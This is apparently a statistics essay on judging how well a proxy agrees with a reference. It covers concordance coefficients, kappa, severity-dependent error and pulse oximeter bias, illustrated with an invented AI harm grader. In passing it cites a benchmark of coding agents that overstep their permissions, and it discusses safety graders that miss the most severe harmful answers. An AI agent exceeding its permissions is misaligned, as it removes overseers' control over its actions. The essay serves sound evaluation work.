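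Because Lin's coefficient favors exaggeration, a team that uses it to choose between two corrections can pick the one with larger errors. The noisier harm grader, for example, has an r of 0.60. Adding 11 points to its scores corrects the mean and leaves a mean squared error of 320 and a coefficient of 0.60. Replacing each score P with the regression prediction, 22.6 + 0.6P, reduces the mean squared error to 256, but the coefficient falls to 0.53 because the predictions vary less than true harm does.

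### The intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's coefficient

The intraclass correlation is older than Lin's coefficient and comes in several versions. All estimate the share of the variance in the readings due to real differences between cases. The consistency version leaves differences between the raters' averages out of the total variance, and the absolute-agreement version includes them.

For the invented grader, the covariance of 240 represents the variance between cases, and the average variance of P and T is 280. Consistency is therefore 240/280 = 0.857. Absolute agreement adds half the squared mean bias, 60.5, to the denominator, which gives 240/340.5 = 0.705, the same as Lin's coefficient. Consistency is unaffected by a constant bias but, unlike r, it changes when the scale is wrong. If the grader's scores were divided by 10, r would stay at 0.95 and consistency would fall to 0.12.

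*Intraclass Correlation*, a handbook chapter, reprints a classic dataset from Shrout and Fleiss (1979) that shows how much the choice of version matters. Four raters scored the same six subjects, and the raters' average scores ranged from 2.5 to 7.7. The intraclass correlation for single ratings is 0.71 when it measures consistency but 0.29 when it measures absolute agreement. If a paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.71 without naming the version, its raters' average scores could differ by about five points.

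Nickerson (1997) questioned how much Lin had added to these existing measures. On several datasets, Nickerson found that Lin's coefficient differed little from an ordinary intraclass correlation, in one case only in the third decimal place. The gap can be larger in very small samples. For the two Shrout and Fleiss raters whose averages differ most, Lin's coefficient is 0.11 and the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation is 0.13. The usual estimate of the intraclass correlation also assumes a particular model of the data, and Chen and Barnhart (2008) note in *Comparison of ICC and CCC for assessing agreement* that its assumptions are often not met in practice. Both measures depend on the spread of the values being measured. Guidance from QIBA, a group that sets standards for medical imaging, calls the intraclass correlation inappropriate for comparing reproducibility across different patient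 populations.

Lin's idea also had a close predecessor in *Bivariate Agreement Coefficients for Reliability of Data* (Krippendorff, 1970), which argued that several apparently unrelated agreement coefficients belong to one family. Their common form, now known as Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. With squared differences, the numerator is the same as Lin's, but the chance benchmark differs. Lin's pairs the proxy score of one case with the true value of another, whereas Krippendorff's draws two values at random from the pooled values of both sources.

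For the invented grader, two random draws from the pool have an average squared difference of 620.5, compared with 681 for Lin's benchmark, because some pairs come from the same source and have no bias between them. Alpha is therefore 1 − 201/620.5 = 0.68, slightly below Lin's 0.70. In a large sample, the two coefficients are equal if there is no mean bias. Pooling makes sense for two human raters who could swap places, but less so for a proxy and its reference.

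### Cohen's kappa and rare labels

When a grader and an expert only label answers harmful or harmless, the usual counterpart of these coefficients is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which the two agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the labels as often as before but independently of the other. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items with 0 or 1 and agree on six. Meg gives two 1s and Owen gives four, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. Kappa is only (0.60 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.09, and alpha is 0.095.

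In each case in the next table, a grader and an expert label 1,000 answers and disagree on 20 of them. The cases differ only in how many answers each rater calls harmful.

| Each calls harmful | Both call harmful | Only one calls harmful | Neither | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 20 | 490 | 98% | 50% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 90 | 20 | 890 | 98% | 82% | 0.89 |
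| 20 | 10 | 20 | 970 | 98% | 96% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 980 | 98% | 98% | −0.01 |

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewrites kappa as 1 − (disagreement rate) / (1 − Pe), which explains the fall. When a label is rare, 1 − Pe is tiny, so a few disagreements are enough to bring the ratio close to 1 and kappa close to 0.

This is the problem of spread again, because a rare label means that the values vary little. If harmful is coded as 1 and harmless as 0, Lin's formula gives exactly the kappas in the table. The same holds for ordered ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, if kappa weights each disagreement by its squared size.

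Recent tests of AI judges have produced similar results. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting arguments from court decisions, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating, although the two sets of scores matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point.

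Both papers attribute the low values to the "kappa paradox" that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990, in which kappa is low despite high raw agreement. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the judge is reliable. In the table's bottom row, the grader and the expert never agree that an answer is harmful, and the kappa of −0.01 reflects that better than the 98% raw agreement does. In other datasets, one category is almost empty. For *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five models sorted prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. By majority vote, all 320 prompts in one collection were requests for code. Average agreement was 98.9%, and kappa was uninformative.

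Researchers disagree about how well kappa handles unequal classes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests chatbot answers to users with symptoms of psychosis, chose kappa for its robustness to unequal classes. It found values from 0.56 to 0.75 between three AI judges and the human consensus. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa, because skewed labels can lower kappa even when judges usually match.

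A grader that always answers "harmless" gets a kappa of 0, however rare harm is. But kappas are not comparable between datasets with different rates of harm. A grader that correctly labels 95% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones has a kappa with a perfect expert of 0.90 if half the answers are harmful and 0.26 if 1% are. Publishing the four counts behind the kappa (answers labeled harmful by both, by only the grader, by only the expert, and by neither) would let readers see how many harmful answers the grader missed and how many there were in total.

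## When bias or error changes with severity

A single coefficient or pair of limits describes a proxy well only if the proxy errs in the same way on mild and severe cases. In the invented example, the harm grader's bias grows with harm. Random error can also grow with severity, and statisticians call this heteroscedastic error. Taffé and colleagues report finding it in studies of energy use in critically ill children, blood pressure devices and the phone app that estimates calories.

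### Large errors on a few severe cases

Suppose the grader still follows P = 5 + 0.6T + error, but the error has a standard deviation of 2 for 95% of answers and 12 for the most severe 5%. If true harm is normally distributed, the severe group starts at a harm of about 73. The average error variance is 0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 12² = 11, compared with 16 for the original grader. The correlation is 12 / √(144 + 11) = 0.96, compared with 0.95 for the original, so the uneven grader looks slightly better. Its mean squared difference from true harm is also slightly lower, at 196 instead of 201.

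Suppose a team wants to block answers with a true harm of 70 or more. It sets the threshold at 47, the average score of answers with a true harm of exactly 70. The table shows how often each grader fails to block a severe answer.

| True harm | Average score | Missed by the original grader | Missed by the uneven grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 23% | 40% |
| 80 | 53 | 7% | 31% |
| 90 | 59 | 0.1% | 16% |
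| All of the most severe 5% | 54 | 11% | 30% |

The uneven grader does better just below the team's target. It wrongly blocks 7% of answers with a true harm of 65, while the original grader blocks 23%. Users would therefore complain less about the uneven grader, even though it misses more of the worst answers.

These misses barely lower the correlation because it gives every case the same weight, however harmful a mistake would be. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 throughout, r would be 0.99. Raising the standard deviation to 12 for the most severe answers lowers r by only about 0.02.

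### Why the usual corrections and limits fail

The correction for range restriction requires constant error variance, as Gross and Fleischman note in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, so it doesn't work for the uneven grader. A team that tests this grader on routine answers, where harm has a standard deviation of 5, finds an r of 0.83, which the formula raises to 0.99. One that tests only the most severe 5% finds 0.35, which the formula raises to 0.71. The true r for the whole population is 0.96. Both corrections miss it because they apply one group's error variance to the whole population.

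A single pair of limits of agreement has a similar problem. For the uneven grader the limits are −28.0 and 6.0, slightly closer together than the original grader's −28.5 and 6.5. Most of that width comes from the proportional bias. With that bias removed, a single pair of limits for the random error is ±6.5 points. The range that holds 95% of errors is ±3.9 for the milder answers and ±23.5 for the severe ones. About 97% of all errors lie within ±6.5, but 59% of the errors on severe answers lie outside that range.

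Bland and Altman wrote in 1986 that when bias or error changes with severity in a pattern too complicated for a simple transformation, the ordinary limits of agreement tend to be too far apart, so they should not lead anyone to accept a poor method. The limits are too far apart for most of the uneven grader's answers, but a safety team that relied on this reasoning would accept the grader because of its mild cases.

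Automatic checks for uneven error can miss it too. *Reliability of mobility measures in older medical patients with cognitive impairment* treats a Kendall's tau above 0.1 between the absolute differences and the means as a sign of heteroscedastic error. For the uneven grader, tau between the size of the random error and true harm is only about 0.08, because fewer than one in ten pairs of answers combine a severe answer with a milder one. A plot of the errors against harm would show the problem more clearly if it included enough severe answers.

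### Logarithms turn differences into ratios

If errors grow in proportion to the quantity measured, taking logarithms can make them roughly constant. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so an error of 20% has the same size on the log scale at every level.

Bland and Altman compared ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart's muscle fibres shorten, taken along the heart's long and short axes. The differences scattered far more widely at high speeds, so they took the logarithm of every measurement and calculated the limits of agreement in the usual way. The mean difference was 0.003, with limits of −0.098 and 0.106. Converting the limits back from logarithms gives ratios of 0.80 and 1.27, so for about 95% of cases, one measurement was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other. Some relation between the differences and the means remained after the transformation.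 Bland and Altman advise against other transformations because only the logarithm gives limits that are easy to interpret when converted back.

Readers who prefer differences can use a formula from *Reliability of mobility measures in older medical patients with cognitive impairment*, which turns log limits of ±a into

±2X(10ᵃ − 1) / (10ᵃ + 1)

where X is the mean of the two readings. For the heart data, a is about 0.102 if we ignore the tiny bias, so the limits are about ±23% of the mean.

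Logarithms are less suitable for the harm grader. Its average score is 1.10 times the true harm when harm is 10, 0.73 times when harm is 40 and 0.66 times when harm is 80, so the ratio also changes with severity. A harmless answer may have a true harm of zero, which has no logarithm.

### Limits that follow a regression line

Bland and Altman published a more flexible method in 1999, which lets both the bias and the scatter change with the size of the measurement. Chatfield, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *blandaltman*, and MedCalc's *Bland-Altman plot*, a software manual, both set out the steps:

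1. Regress the differences D on the averages A of the two measurements. The fitted line, b₀ + b₁A, estimates the bias at each level.
2. Subtract the line from the differences, remove the minus signs from what is left, and regress these absolute residuals on A. The new line, c₀ + c₁A, estimates the typical size of the scatter at each level.
3. Convert the typical size into a standard deviation. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is √(π/2), or 1.25, times the average absolute residual.
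4. Multiply by 1.96 as usual. Since 1.96 × 1.25 is about 2.46, the limits are b₀ + b₁A ± 2.46(c₀ + c₁A).

Chatfield and colleagues applied the regression method to two blood tests for a protein that indicates vitamin A deficiency, using 206 samples from pregnant women. The ordinary limits would be −0.50 and 0.29 micromoles per litre. The regression limits are −0.22 and 0.06 for samples averaging 0.5, but −0.87 and 0.58 for samples averaging 2. The ordinary limits would therefore be almost three times too wide for women with low levels, whom the test is meant to find. Taking logarithms also worked well, giving ratio limits of 0.64 and 1.27 that barely changed with the level.

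For the harm grader, the horizontal axis can show true harm (T) instead of the average, because the invented reference has no error. The bias line is then 5 − 0.4T. The next table shows the limits the method would give for each grader in a very large sample, and the range that actually contains 95% of the uneven grader's differences.

| True harm | Expected bias | Original grader: limits | Uneven grader: regression limits | Uneven grader: actual range |
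|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1 | −6.8 to 8.8 | −0.9 to 2.9 | −2.9 to 4.9 |
| 40 | −11 | −18.8 to −3.2 | −15.9 to −6.1 | −14.9 to −7.1 |
| 70 | −23 | −30.8 to −15.2 | −30.9 to −15.1 | −26.9 to −19.1 |
| 80 | −27 | −34.8 to −19.2 | −35.9 to −18.1 | −50.5 to −3.5 |

The method works for the original grader. For the uneven grader, it estimates the bias correctly but understates the scatter in severe cases, because a straight line cannot fit a sudden jump from 2 to 12. At a true harm of 80, it estimates an error standard deviation of 4.6. A team that suspects such a jump should calculate the scatter separately for severe cases, or fit a curve.

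### Quantile limits

Another approach doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. Its simplest version sorts them and uses the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% as the limits. Gerke (2020), in *Nonparametric Limits of Agreement in Method Comparison Studies*, tested six ways to estimate these values on simulated data from six distributions. The simplest of the six, a weighted average of the two nearest observations, did best in samples of 50. Its limits contained about 95% of the population on average, but in one sample in 20 they contained less than about 90%.

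These limits are still the same at every level of severity. For the uneven grader's random error they would be ±4.8, which excludes exactly 5% of answers overall but 69% of the severe ones. Because the limits don't depend on how far outside them an error falls, they hide the severe errors even more than the ordinary limits do.

Quantile regression avoids this by letting the cut-off values change with the size of the measurement. It fits one line with 2.5% of the differences below it, another with 97.5% below it, and a third through the median. *Rethinking the Bland-Altman plot when quantifying virtual coronary physiology* (Taylor, Saxton and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a safety proxy from cardiology, an estimate of fractional flow reserve from X-ray images. Fractional flow reserve measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well blood gets past a narrowing in a heart artery, and the threshold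 for diagnosis is 0.80. The reference measurement is invasive.

| Average of the two measurements | Median bias | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (mild disease) | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.09 |
| 0.80 (threshold) | +0.03 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| 0.70 (more severe disease) | +0.07 | −0.31 to 0.37 |
| Ordinary limits for all levels | −0.01 (mean) | −0.28 to 0.26 |

The ordinary limits of agreement are three times too wide for mild disease and too narrow for severe disease. They also obscure a bias that occurs only when the artery is in poor condition, in which case one measurement indicates a healthier artery than the other.

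A European trial failed to show that treatment guided by the virtual measurement was no worse than treatment guided by the invasive one at preventing deaths and other major cardiac events. Taylor and colleagues think the likely reason was poorer agreement than expected, since validation studies with many mild cases can make the proxy look better than it is in practice. The trial did not test this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with the limits in the table. A straight quantile line can also be too simple. Like the regression method, it would have trouble with the uneven grader's sudden jump.

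### Taffé's method

Random errors in the reference can make the differences slope even when there is no proportional bias, as the dispute over the Bland–Altman plot showed. In *Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies*, Taffé (2018) separates the two by measuring each case several times with the reference.

The estimate of each case's true value is the average of its repeated readings, pulled somewhat towards the average of all cases. The pull is stronger when the readings are few or noisy. Regressing the new method's readings on these estimates gives an intercept α, which is the constant bias, and a slope β, which differs from 1 if there is proportional bias. At a true value x, the total bias is α + (β − 1)x. The absolute residuals then show how each method's random error changes with x, as in Bland and Altman's regression. Recalibrating the new method's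 readings y as (y − α)/β puts both methods on the same scale, so that their random errors can be compared.

Taffé tested his method on 100 simulated people, each with 10 to 15 reference readings and one new reading. The new readings followed the rule −4 + 1.2x, but a Bland–Altman plot seemed to show no bias. Taffé's method estimated the constants as −3.85 and 1.19. Over 1,000 simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true constants 97% and 95% of the time with the pull towards the overall average, but only 80% and 75% of the time with plain averages.

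Taffé compared an automatic blood pressure machine with a human observer, using real readings from 85 people. The Bland–Altman plot suggested a constant bias, but his method gave an α of 34.0 and a β of 0.86. By that estimate, the machine read about 20 points too high at a true pressure of 100 and 5 points too high at 200. Even after recalibration, its random errors were much larger than the observer's. However, each person had only three readings, and Taffé recommends at least 8 to 12 from the reference to estimate the size of random errors reliably.

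For a harm grader, this would mean asking about ten people to rate each answer independently. Taffé's method also works if the repeated readings come from the new instrument, here the grader, and running it ten times is much cheaper. But a grader that scores an answer wrongly will probably make the same mistake every time, and the method would count that repeated mistake as real harm.

Recalibration corrects the uneven grader's average scores but not their scatter. Dividing the scores by 0.6 also divides the errors by 0.6, so on the scale of true harm their standard deviation is 3.3 for milder answers and 20 for severe ones. The threshold of 47 becomes 70, and the grader still misses 40% of answers with a true harm of 75.

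Taffé (2022), in *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement*, reports this by calculating the coverage probability (the share of differences within a tolerance) separately at each true value. With a tolerance of ±10 points, the recalibrated grader is close enough for 97% of answers overall, but only 38% of severe ones, compared with 99.7% of milder ones. Taffé also allows the tolerance to widen as the true value rises. This makes sense for many medical measurements, but in a safety filter it would allow larger errors on severe answers, where errors do the most damage.

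### Scores with a floor or a ceiling

Bias and scatter also change with severity when a scale has fixed ends. Mistakes at either end can only push scores towards the middle, so even random mistakes make the differences slope downward. The ends also limit the scatter. Taylor and colleagues point out that if two measurements of fractional flow reserve average 0.95, they can differ by at most 0.10, because neither can exceed 1.

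A ceiling can make a grader look very precise. Suppose the original harm grader cannot give a score above 50. Almost all answers with a true harm above 90 then get exactly 50, so repeated scores would match and the residuals would be tiny. But the bias would grow by one point for each further point of harm, and the correlation would fall only from 0.95 to 0.94. Recalibration cannot fix this, because the scores no longer contain the information needed to tell a bad answer from a catastrophic one.

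If the human scale also has a ceiling, the data may not show the bias at all. When the top rating is 5, the raters and the grader may both give a 5 to instructions for a pipe bomb and to instructions for a nerve agent, and a validation study would record perfect agreement on both.

### How many severe cases a study needs

The precision of the limits for severe cases depends on the number of severe cases, not on the size of the whole study. For the uneven grader's severe group, the standard error of each limit is approximately √(3 × 12²/n), where n is the number of severe answers. If the team labels a random sample, only about one answer in 20 will be severe.

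| Answers labelled | Severe answers | 95% margin for each limit of the severe group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | ±26 |
| 200 | 10 | ±15 |
| 1,000 | 50 | ±6 |
| 4,000 | 200 | ±3 |

With 100 labelled answers, the margin is larger than the limit's 23.5-point distance from zero. The approximate margins for small groups are also too narrow on the outer side. For the 17 peak-flow readings, the approximate interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45, but an exact calculation by Chatfield and colleagues runs from −124 to −53. Quantile limits need even more data. Gerke's simplest estimator needs at least 40 cases, and finding 40 severe ones would mean labelling about 800 random answers.

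Estimating the share of dangerous answers that fall below the threshold is just as demanding. To measure a miss rate of 40% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs about 92 answers with a true harm near 75. Answers with a true harm between 70 and 80 make up 4.4% of the population, so a random sample would need about 2,100 answers.

It takes less work to collect severe cases on purpose, for example from past incidents. This would inflate r, but it wouldn't distort limits that the team calculates separately at each level of true harm, as long as the collected cases resemble the severe cases the grader will be used on. If the team finds severe cases by looking for high human ratings, it should get a new, independent rating of each case before measuring the grader's error, because some of the original ratings will be too high by chance.

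## Hospital and laboratory records: the case of pulse oximeters

Even separate limits for mild and severe cases can mislead if a proxy errs differently for different groups of people. Pulse oximeters have a long record of this problem, because hospital staff act when a reading crosses a threshold and sometimes also measure the oxygen in the same patient's arterial blood.

In their 1986 paper, Bland and Altman used the pulse oximeter, then a new technique, as their example of good agreement. An older oxygen saturation monitor read 0.42 percentage points higher on average, with limits of agreement of −2.0 and 2.8 points. Bland and Altman were confident that the oximeter could replace the monitor in clinical use.

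### How pooled limits hide a subgroup

Those limits describe all the patients together. Suppose an oximeter has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about the same as in the 1986 data. It has no bias for 90% of patients but reads 2 points too high for the other 10%. The pooled bias is only 0.2 points, and the pooled limits are −2.4 and 2.8, barely wider than the ±2.4 it would have without the biased group. For that group, however, 95% of the differences lie between −0.4 and 4.4, and about a quarter exceed the pooled upper limit.

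Correlation is even less sensitive. If blood saturation is spread evenly from 70% to 100%, as in many laboratory tests, the bias in one tenth of the patients lowers r from 0.991 to 0.988.

### What hospital records showed

Sjoding and colleagues (2020) looked for such a bias in the records of adults receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital and of intensive care patients at 178 hospitals. They counted how often blood saturation was actually below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%. This happened in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% from White patients in Michigan, and in 17% and 6% at the other hospitals (summarized by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). Doctors call low oxygen that the oximeter misses occult, or hidden, hypoxemia.

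Three later studies of hospital records had similar results. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, used the first pair of measurements from each of 87,971 hospital encounters, mostly in intensive care. Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, analysed 9,023 pairs from 1,061 children at one Michigan hospital. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, analysed 30,039 pairs from US veterans on general wards.

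| Patients | Oximeter readings counted | Hidden low oxygen, White patients | Hidden low oxygen, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on oxygen, Michigan | 92–96% | 4% | 12% |
| Adults in intensive care, 178 hospitals | 92–96% | 6% | 17% |
| Adults, five databases | 88% or more | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| Children, Michigan | 92% or more | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Veterans on general wards | 92% or more | 15.6% | 19.6% |

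The size of the gap depends partly on which readings a study includes. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, blood saturation was below 88% for 13.4% of readings in White children and 29.3% in Black children. For readings above 96%, the figures were 2.5% and 2.6%. Most of the children's readings were above 96%, so including those readings makes the overall gap look smaller.

This is hard to see from the average bias. The oximeters read on average 3.5 points too high for White children and 4.3 points too high for Black children, with a standard deviation of 5.0 in both groups. These figures give limits of agreement of −6.3 to 13.3 for White children and −5.5 to 14.1 for Black children. Pooling all the children gives −6.1 to 13.5, almost the same as for White children alone, who contributed 78% of the pairs. Among the veterans, the bias was 2.3 points for White patients and 4.0 for Black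 patients, with limits of roughly −11 to 15 and −10 to 18. All of these ranges are several times as wide as the one from 1986.

Wong and colleagues also found that patients with hidden low oxygen died in hospital more often. Among White patients, 26% of those with hidden low oxygen died, compared with 15% of those without it. Among Black patients, the figures were 21% and 15%. The association remained after adjustment for age, sex and organ failure. But the comparison group did not have low blood oxygen. Low oxygen is dangerous even when staff notice it, so we cannot tell from these figures how many patients died because the oximeter missed it.

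### Why a small bias matters near a cut-off

Even an average difference of a point or two can greatly change how often a device misses low oxygen. Suppose staff intervene when the oximeter reads 94% or less, and its random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows how often the oximeter would read above 94% for patients whose true saturation is lower.

| True saturation | Missed if the device has no bias | Missed if it reads 1 point too high | Ratio |
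|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 88% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.6 |

A one-point bias has the same effect as lowering the threshold by one point for that group of patients. The extra misses are most common just below the threshold, but the ratio between the two miss rates is largest for patients further below it.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home, with instructions to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less. Staff recorded the oximeter readings and then immediately took arterial blood, which produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements.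 They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records colour.

On average, the five models read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the oximeters read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model. The rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. False alarms were less common for dark skin, as expected from a device that reads too high. Martin and colleagues concluded that neither average bias nor the overall error figure that regulators use adequately reflected these differences.

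The same reading can therefore mean different things for different patients. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a 5% risk of hidden low oxygen corresponded to a reading of 94% for White patients and 97% for Black and Hispanic patients. Such differences can also affect long-term care. According to the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk*, people with diseases such as emphysema can qualify for oxygen at home if their saturation is below 88%, so a patient whose oximeter reads too high might not qualify.

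Some thresholds apply to a fall in the reading instead of its level. One way of diagnosing sleep apnoea counts the pauses in breathing that lower oxygen saturation by at least 4 points. HealthDay's *Pulse Oximetry-Based Scoring May Miss Sleep Apnea Events in Black Patients* (2026) reports that Azarbarzin and colleagues found about 20% fewer of these breathing events met the criterion in Black participants than in White ones. When they scored the events by changes in heart rate, the two groups had similar results. A constant bias cannot explain the gap, because it cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another. The gap could arise because the oximeter's readings fall less than the true saturation, or because oxygen falls by different amounts in the two groups during these events.

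### The manufacturer's laboratory study

Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, found almost no difference between Black and White volunteers. Both authors were executives at Masimo, which makes the oximeter they tested. They reanalysed laboratory data from 75 healthy people who had breathed progressively less oxygen, which lowered their saturation from 100% to about 70%. At each of six saturation levels, researchers recorded oximeter readings and took arterial blood at the same time.

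| | Black volunteers | White volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 36 |
| Pairs of measurements | 3,201 | 3,982 |
| Mean bias (points) | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Standard deviation of differences | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Limits of agreement | −2.9 to 2.5 | −2.7 to 2.6 |
| Hidden low oxygen at readings of 92–96% | 0% | 0.2% |

The small difference in bias is in the opposite direction from the one in the hospital records. The 7,183 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because each person contributed dozens of them, but a large average bias in one group would still have been visible.

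*Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* also supports the claim that some devices work about equally well on light and dark skin. It pooled nine studies of one device, with more than 10,000 data points. The only significant difference in bias between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%.

### Why the studies disagree

One of Barker and Wilson's objections to the hospital studies was that many matched measurements taken up to 5 or 10 minutes apart. Under the international standard for oximeters, readings more than 30 seconds apart do not count as simultaneous. A patient's saturation can change within minutes, which helps explain why the differences scatter more widely in hospital records than in the laboratory. But changes unrelated to race would add scatter in both groups without making their average bias differ.

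Valbuena and colleagues checked whether the time between measurements affected the result. When they allowed up to 10 minutes, the adjusted rate of hidden low oxygen was 4.0 percentage points higher in Black veterans than in White veterans. The gap was 3.7 points with a limit of 5 minutes and 4.6 points with a limit of 2 minutes. Martin and colleagues avoided most of the timing problem by taking blood immediately after the oximeter reading, and they still found a gap.

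Another objection was that hospital studies usually combined several makes of oximeter, which is a good reason not to blame every device. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* tested 34 healthy people and found that nine of the 11 devices did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. The problem therefore appears in some laboratory studies too. Martin and colleagues identified every model they tested, but none was made by Masimo, so their results do not contradict the company's claim about its own device. Barker and Wilson themselves cite a study of infants with low oxygen in which the bias differed between dark and light skin by 1.4 points for a Masimo oximeter and 2.4 points for a competitor's device.

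The hospital studies also relied mostly on recorded race, a crude substitute for skin tone. In Masimo's laboratory, the Black volunteers ranged from 4 to 9 on a skin-colour scale and the White volunteers from 1 to 4. If pigment causes the error, mixing skin tones within each group will usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Race can also be associated with other causes of error, such as illness, which could make the gap look larger. Martin and colleagues reduced both problems by measuring skin tone and adjusting for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

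Illness may be the most important difference between the laboratory and the hospital. Oximeters need a pulse in the finger, and sick patients often have poor circulation. In 2022, an expert panel advising the FDA said that poor blood flow and other factors besides pigment explained some of the difference in performance. Barker and Wilson studied healthy volunteers without such complications, which they consider partly a strength because it isolates the effect of skin colour. But if dark skin causes larger errors when circulation is poor, a study of healthy people will miss the errors that matter in intensive care.

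Hospital records have a different weakness, because doctors choose whose blood to test. Wong and colleagues found that White patients had an arterial blood test in 5.6% of hospital encounters and Black patients in 2.8%. On the veterans' general wards, patients had fewer than two such tests for every 1,000 days with oximeter readings. If doctors mainly order the test when they suspect a problem, the paired blood and oximeter readings will contain more hidden low oxygen than ordinary oximeter readings. Valbuena and colleagues estimated that the racial difference meant 573,000 additional missed cases among Black veterans over seven years. The estimate assumes that hidden low oxygen was as common in patients without a blood test, so the true number may be much lower.

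The usual measure of hidden low oxygen is the share of reassuring readings that are wrong. This share also depends on how ill each group is, because it rises when more patients have low oxygen, even if the device works equally well for everyone. In the children's study, Black patients needed a ventilator in 70% of hospital stays and White patients in 58%. After adjustment for the oximeter reading, age, sex and the severity of circulatory illness, the odds of hidden low oxygen were still about twice as high for Black children as for White children. Martin and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they started with patients whose blood oxygen was low and asked how often the oximeter missed it.

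A hospital could try to correct each patient's oximeter readings after one blood test. Valbuena and colleagues examined veterans who had two pairs of oximeter and blood measurements on the same day. Among White patients with a later oximeter reading of 92%, about 32% had low oxygen if the oximeter had first read at least 2.5 points too high, compared with 2.7% if the first pair had agreed closely. Some of the error therefore persists within a patient. For Black patients whose first pair had agreed closely, the estimate was 12.9%, but its confidence interval ran from below zero to 29%, so these data cannot show whether one close match makes later readings safe.

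### Which devices pass depends on the test

Regulators judge oximeters mainly by ARMS, the root mean square difference between the oximeter's readings and the blood measurements. In 2013, the FDA recommended testing at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Suppose ARMS is 2 points for eight light-skinned people and 5 points for two dark-skinned people, with the same number of readings from each person. The overall ARMS is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²) = 2.9 points, which would meet the usual limit of 3.

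*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) compared 34 oximeters in healthy adults under old and expected rules. At least a quarter of the participants had dark skin. In groups of 24 people, the number of devices that passed varied enormously:

| Test | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| 2017 international standard (error of at most 4%) | 28 |
| 2013 FDA guidance (error of at most 3%) | 22 |
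| Anticipated international standard, including a limit on differences by skin tone | 21 |
| Anticipated FDA criteria, including a limit on differences by skin tone | 1 |

Only 11 of the 34 devices read higher for dark skin than for light skin across the whole range from 70% to 100%, so although only one device passed, the other 33 were not necessarily all biased. The result also depended on who took part, since 18 of the devices could either pass or fail in simulations that selected different groups of participants.

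A group of 24 may include only six people with dark skin. Suppose individuals' average errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the device has no bias related to skin tone. A comparison of the six dark-skinned people with the other 18 would still have a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, so the observed difference would have to be almost exactly zero to prove that the true difference is below 1.5 points. With 50 people in each group, the margin would be ±0.6. In the study, more devices passed when the groups were larger than 24.

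### The US draft criteria

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of measurements. Researchers would sort participants into three groups by comparing their foreheads with a printed skin colour scale, and each group would contain at least a quarter of the participants. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument where the sensor touches the skin. An oximeter would have to meet three criteria, each with statistical confidence:

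- The overall root mean square error is below 3%.
- The largest difference in average bias between the three skin colour groups is below 3.5 points at blood saturations of 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points above 85%.
- The difference in average bias across 100 points on the instrument's skin tone scale stays within the same limits.

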